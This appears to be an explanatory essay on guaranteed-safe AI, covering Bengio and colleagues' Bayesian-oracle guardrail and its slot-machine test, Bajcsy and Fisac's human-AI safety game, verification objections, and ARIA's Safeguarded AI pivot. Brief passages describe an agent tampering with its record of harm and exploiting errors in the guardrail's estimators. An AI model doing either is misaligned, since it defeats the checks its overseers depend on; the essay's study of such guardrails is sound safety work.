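The first bound is wrong if the true chance is higher than 1 in 10,000. The second is valid as long as the set contains the truth. Widening the set makes this more likely but lets fewer actions pass, as with a bound on model error.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under every behaviour in the set. For a pedestrian, the model would then need a limit on speed, but not a prediction of where the pedestrian will go.

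### A bound from cautious theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use data to decide which models to keep. They call each model a *theory*. It assigns probabilities to observations, and to harm if the agent takes a given action. The method has four steps:

1. Give each theory on a list a prior probability. Let w be the prior of the true theory.
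2. Update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
3. Rank the theories by their updated probability. Keep each one that has at least a fraction ρ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action, and reject the action if this exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee depends on how far the true theory's probability can fall. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its probability never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δw. When that holds and ρ is less than δw, step 3 always keeps the true theory, because the combined probability in that step can't exceed 1, and so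 the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound from step 4.

The observations don't have to be independent, so the agent's own actions can influence them. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In that case, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm eventually gives a valid bound, but the theorem doesn't establish how many observations this takes.

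Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior. Setting ρ also requires a known lower bound on w. With w = 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, ρ must be below 1 in 100,000, so a theory with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can block an action. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a w of about 10⁻³⁰, and theories far less probable than 1 in 100,000 can block actions.

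The definition of harm also matters. In the paper's main example, harm depends only on the next state, so the guardrail could let a car coast until it can no longer avoid a wall. If only one theory remained, counting any exit from its safe set as harm would prevent this. When several remain, the safe set has to account for all of them at once, as at the fork with the hidden tree.

### How tight the bound was

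Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features on a hidden list. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps.

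With w = 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 1,024ρ. This minimum is about 95% when ρ = 0.00005 and falls to zero when ρ reaches about 0.001.

When ρ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When ρ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the predicted harm over all theories, a method that has no such guarantee.

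In a separate test with randomly chosen actions, the bound at larger values of ρ held far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large ρ usually gave too low an estimate. The limit on harm also applies to each action separately. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion in about 93% of episodes.

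The experiment could compute the probability of each of the 1,024 theories. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to estimate these probabilities. They list the networks' errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit those errors.

### People's responses as part of the dynamics

An AI's words can cause harm through what people do in response. In an example from *Human-AI Safety*, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends a bowl without saying what kind, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. A safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

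Bajcsy and Fisac, who wrote the paper, treat this as a game. The state covers the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state z. The AI can't see the first two, so the safe set has to be a set of internal states. For each z, the designer specifies which responses r the person might make. The safety equation then has the same form as for a disturbance w, with r replacing w. Like ReGuard's, the paper's value function averages over what the AI might observe next, so it isn't a strict worst case.

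The guarantee's usefulness depends on which responses the designer assumes are possible. If the child might do anything, no reply is safe, because the child could use a metal bowl whatever the chatbot recommends. If the designer assumes that children follow instructions, the careful reply is safe, but the proof doesn't cover a child who ignores it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative AI to predict the range of plausible responses, since it has learned from so much human behaviour. They don't test this, and the guarantee wouldn't cover a response that the model failed to predict.

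Under Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the AI never enters an internal state that it classifies as a possible failure, provided that the filter evaluates its fallback policy correctly and people respond only in permitted ways. An AI could meet this guarantee even if it failed to detect that it had hurt someone. They acknowledge that learned systems will probably offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out rare disasters.

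### Can anyone build the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

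Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The modeller would also need data on the body's initial state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. To predict the effects of a misleading chatbot reply, the modeller would have to simulate a mind and might not know whose. Hatfield-Dodds objects similarly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology required would take a thousand years of progress.

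Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But for ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%, and someone still has to justify ε.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a safety proof must cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge could also be in a form that nobody can audit. Their reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world is fairer, and a world model at least makes them explicit, though they may still be false.

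The most convincing reply to Dickson's objection is to narrow the claim. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. The same paper also proposes an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of *any* sequence stays below a bound, and Dickson's objection applies in full to that proposal. The narrow version is much more feasible, but it would not stop the machine from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

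A proof about a machine also has to match the machine being used. Dickson notes that the hardware could have defects or a hidden backdoor, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which system is answering. Verifying the machine would require intensive and continuous inspections.

### Failures that nobody can write down

Harm is harder to specify than a wall. People disagree about borderline cases, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measurable substitute can stop tracking harm once a capable AI optimises for it. They offer a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and an alternative event would have led to a better one. They call applying this to a complex world "to put it mildly, a challenge". Somebody must choose the default and assign a value to every outcome.

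They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to specify what the AI should do. They also point out that failure can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a collision is easy to define, but nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. Defining failure for the whole system works for cars, but not for a chatbot whose failures include psychological harm.

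Another reply is to keep several interpretations of harm and avoid actions that are too risky under any of them. Bengio and colleagues apply this to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory defines harm by what really happened and another by what the record shows. The two make the same predictions until someone tampers with the record, so data alone can't separate them. With a small enough ρ, the guardrail keeps both, and if the first counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this works only if a correct definition of harm is among the candidates.

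### Bounds so wide that nothing passes

A wider set of models with more definitions of harm makes it more likely that every action fails the test. In the two-worlds problem, a guardrail that keeps both worlds must reject both actions. Bengio and colleagues end the episode in their simulation when this happens, but that isn't possible with a moving car. They acknowledge that some theories might wrongly predict harm no matter how much data is collected, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

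Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period gives errors less time to build up and makes the proof easier. The time limit helps only if the AI can still reach the safe mode when its time runs out, so the designer needs to know a safe state it can retreat to. For an agent that designs a drug or advises a government, it's unclear what that state would be, since stopping the agent doesn't undo what people have already done with its output.

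Given these objections, a general guarantee for AI in the open world seems unachievable for now. The case for narrow guarantees is much stronger, especially for software, where the dynamics are the rules of a programming language and the failure set can be a forbidden operation. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Tegmark is more ambitious, and argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

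### What ARIA has changed

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. Its original 2024 plan was to demonstrate powerful AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that such AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding to develop quantitative guarantees for such uses.

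In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the revised plan by the programme's new director, moves the £18 million set aside for this work to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

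The first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in early December 2026, the agency was spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, though the existing projects will run to completion. The team on one of these has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes, and is now working with companies to test its tools.

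There is good evidence that this narrower goal is achievable. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a proof that Anthropic's test environments were cut off from the internet would have had to cover the environments as staff actually configured them, and Ammann lists how to match proofs to real systems as an open problem.

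ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change isn't evidence that world models of physical systems can't work, but it does postpone much of the testing of whether they can. The new plan still includes barrier functions and learned certificates for physical systems, and ARIA is still building and testing the toolkit. It has not yet reported a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee the original plan set out to demonstrate. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another round of funding for applications before then.
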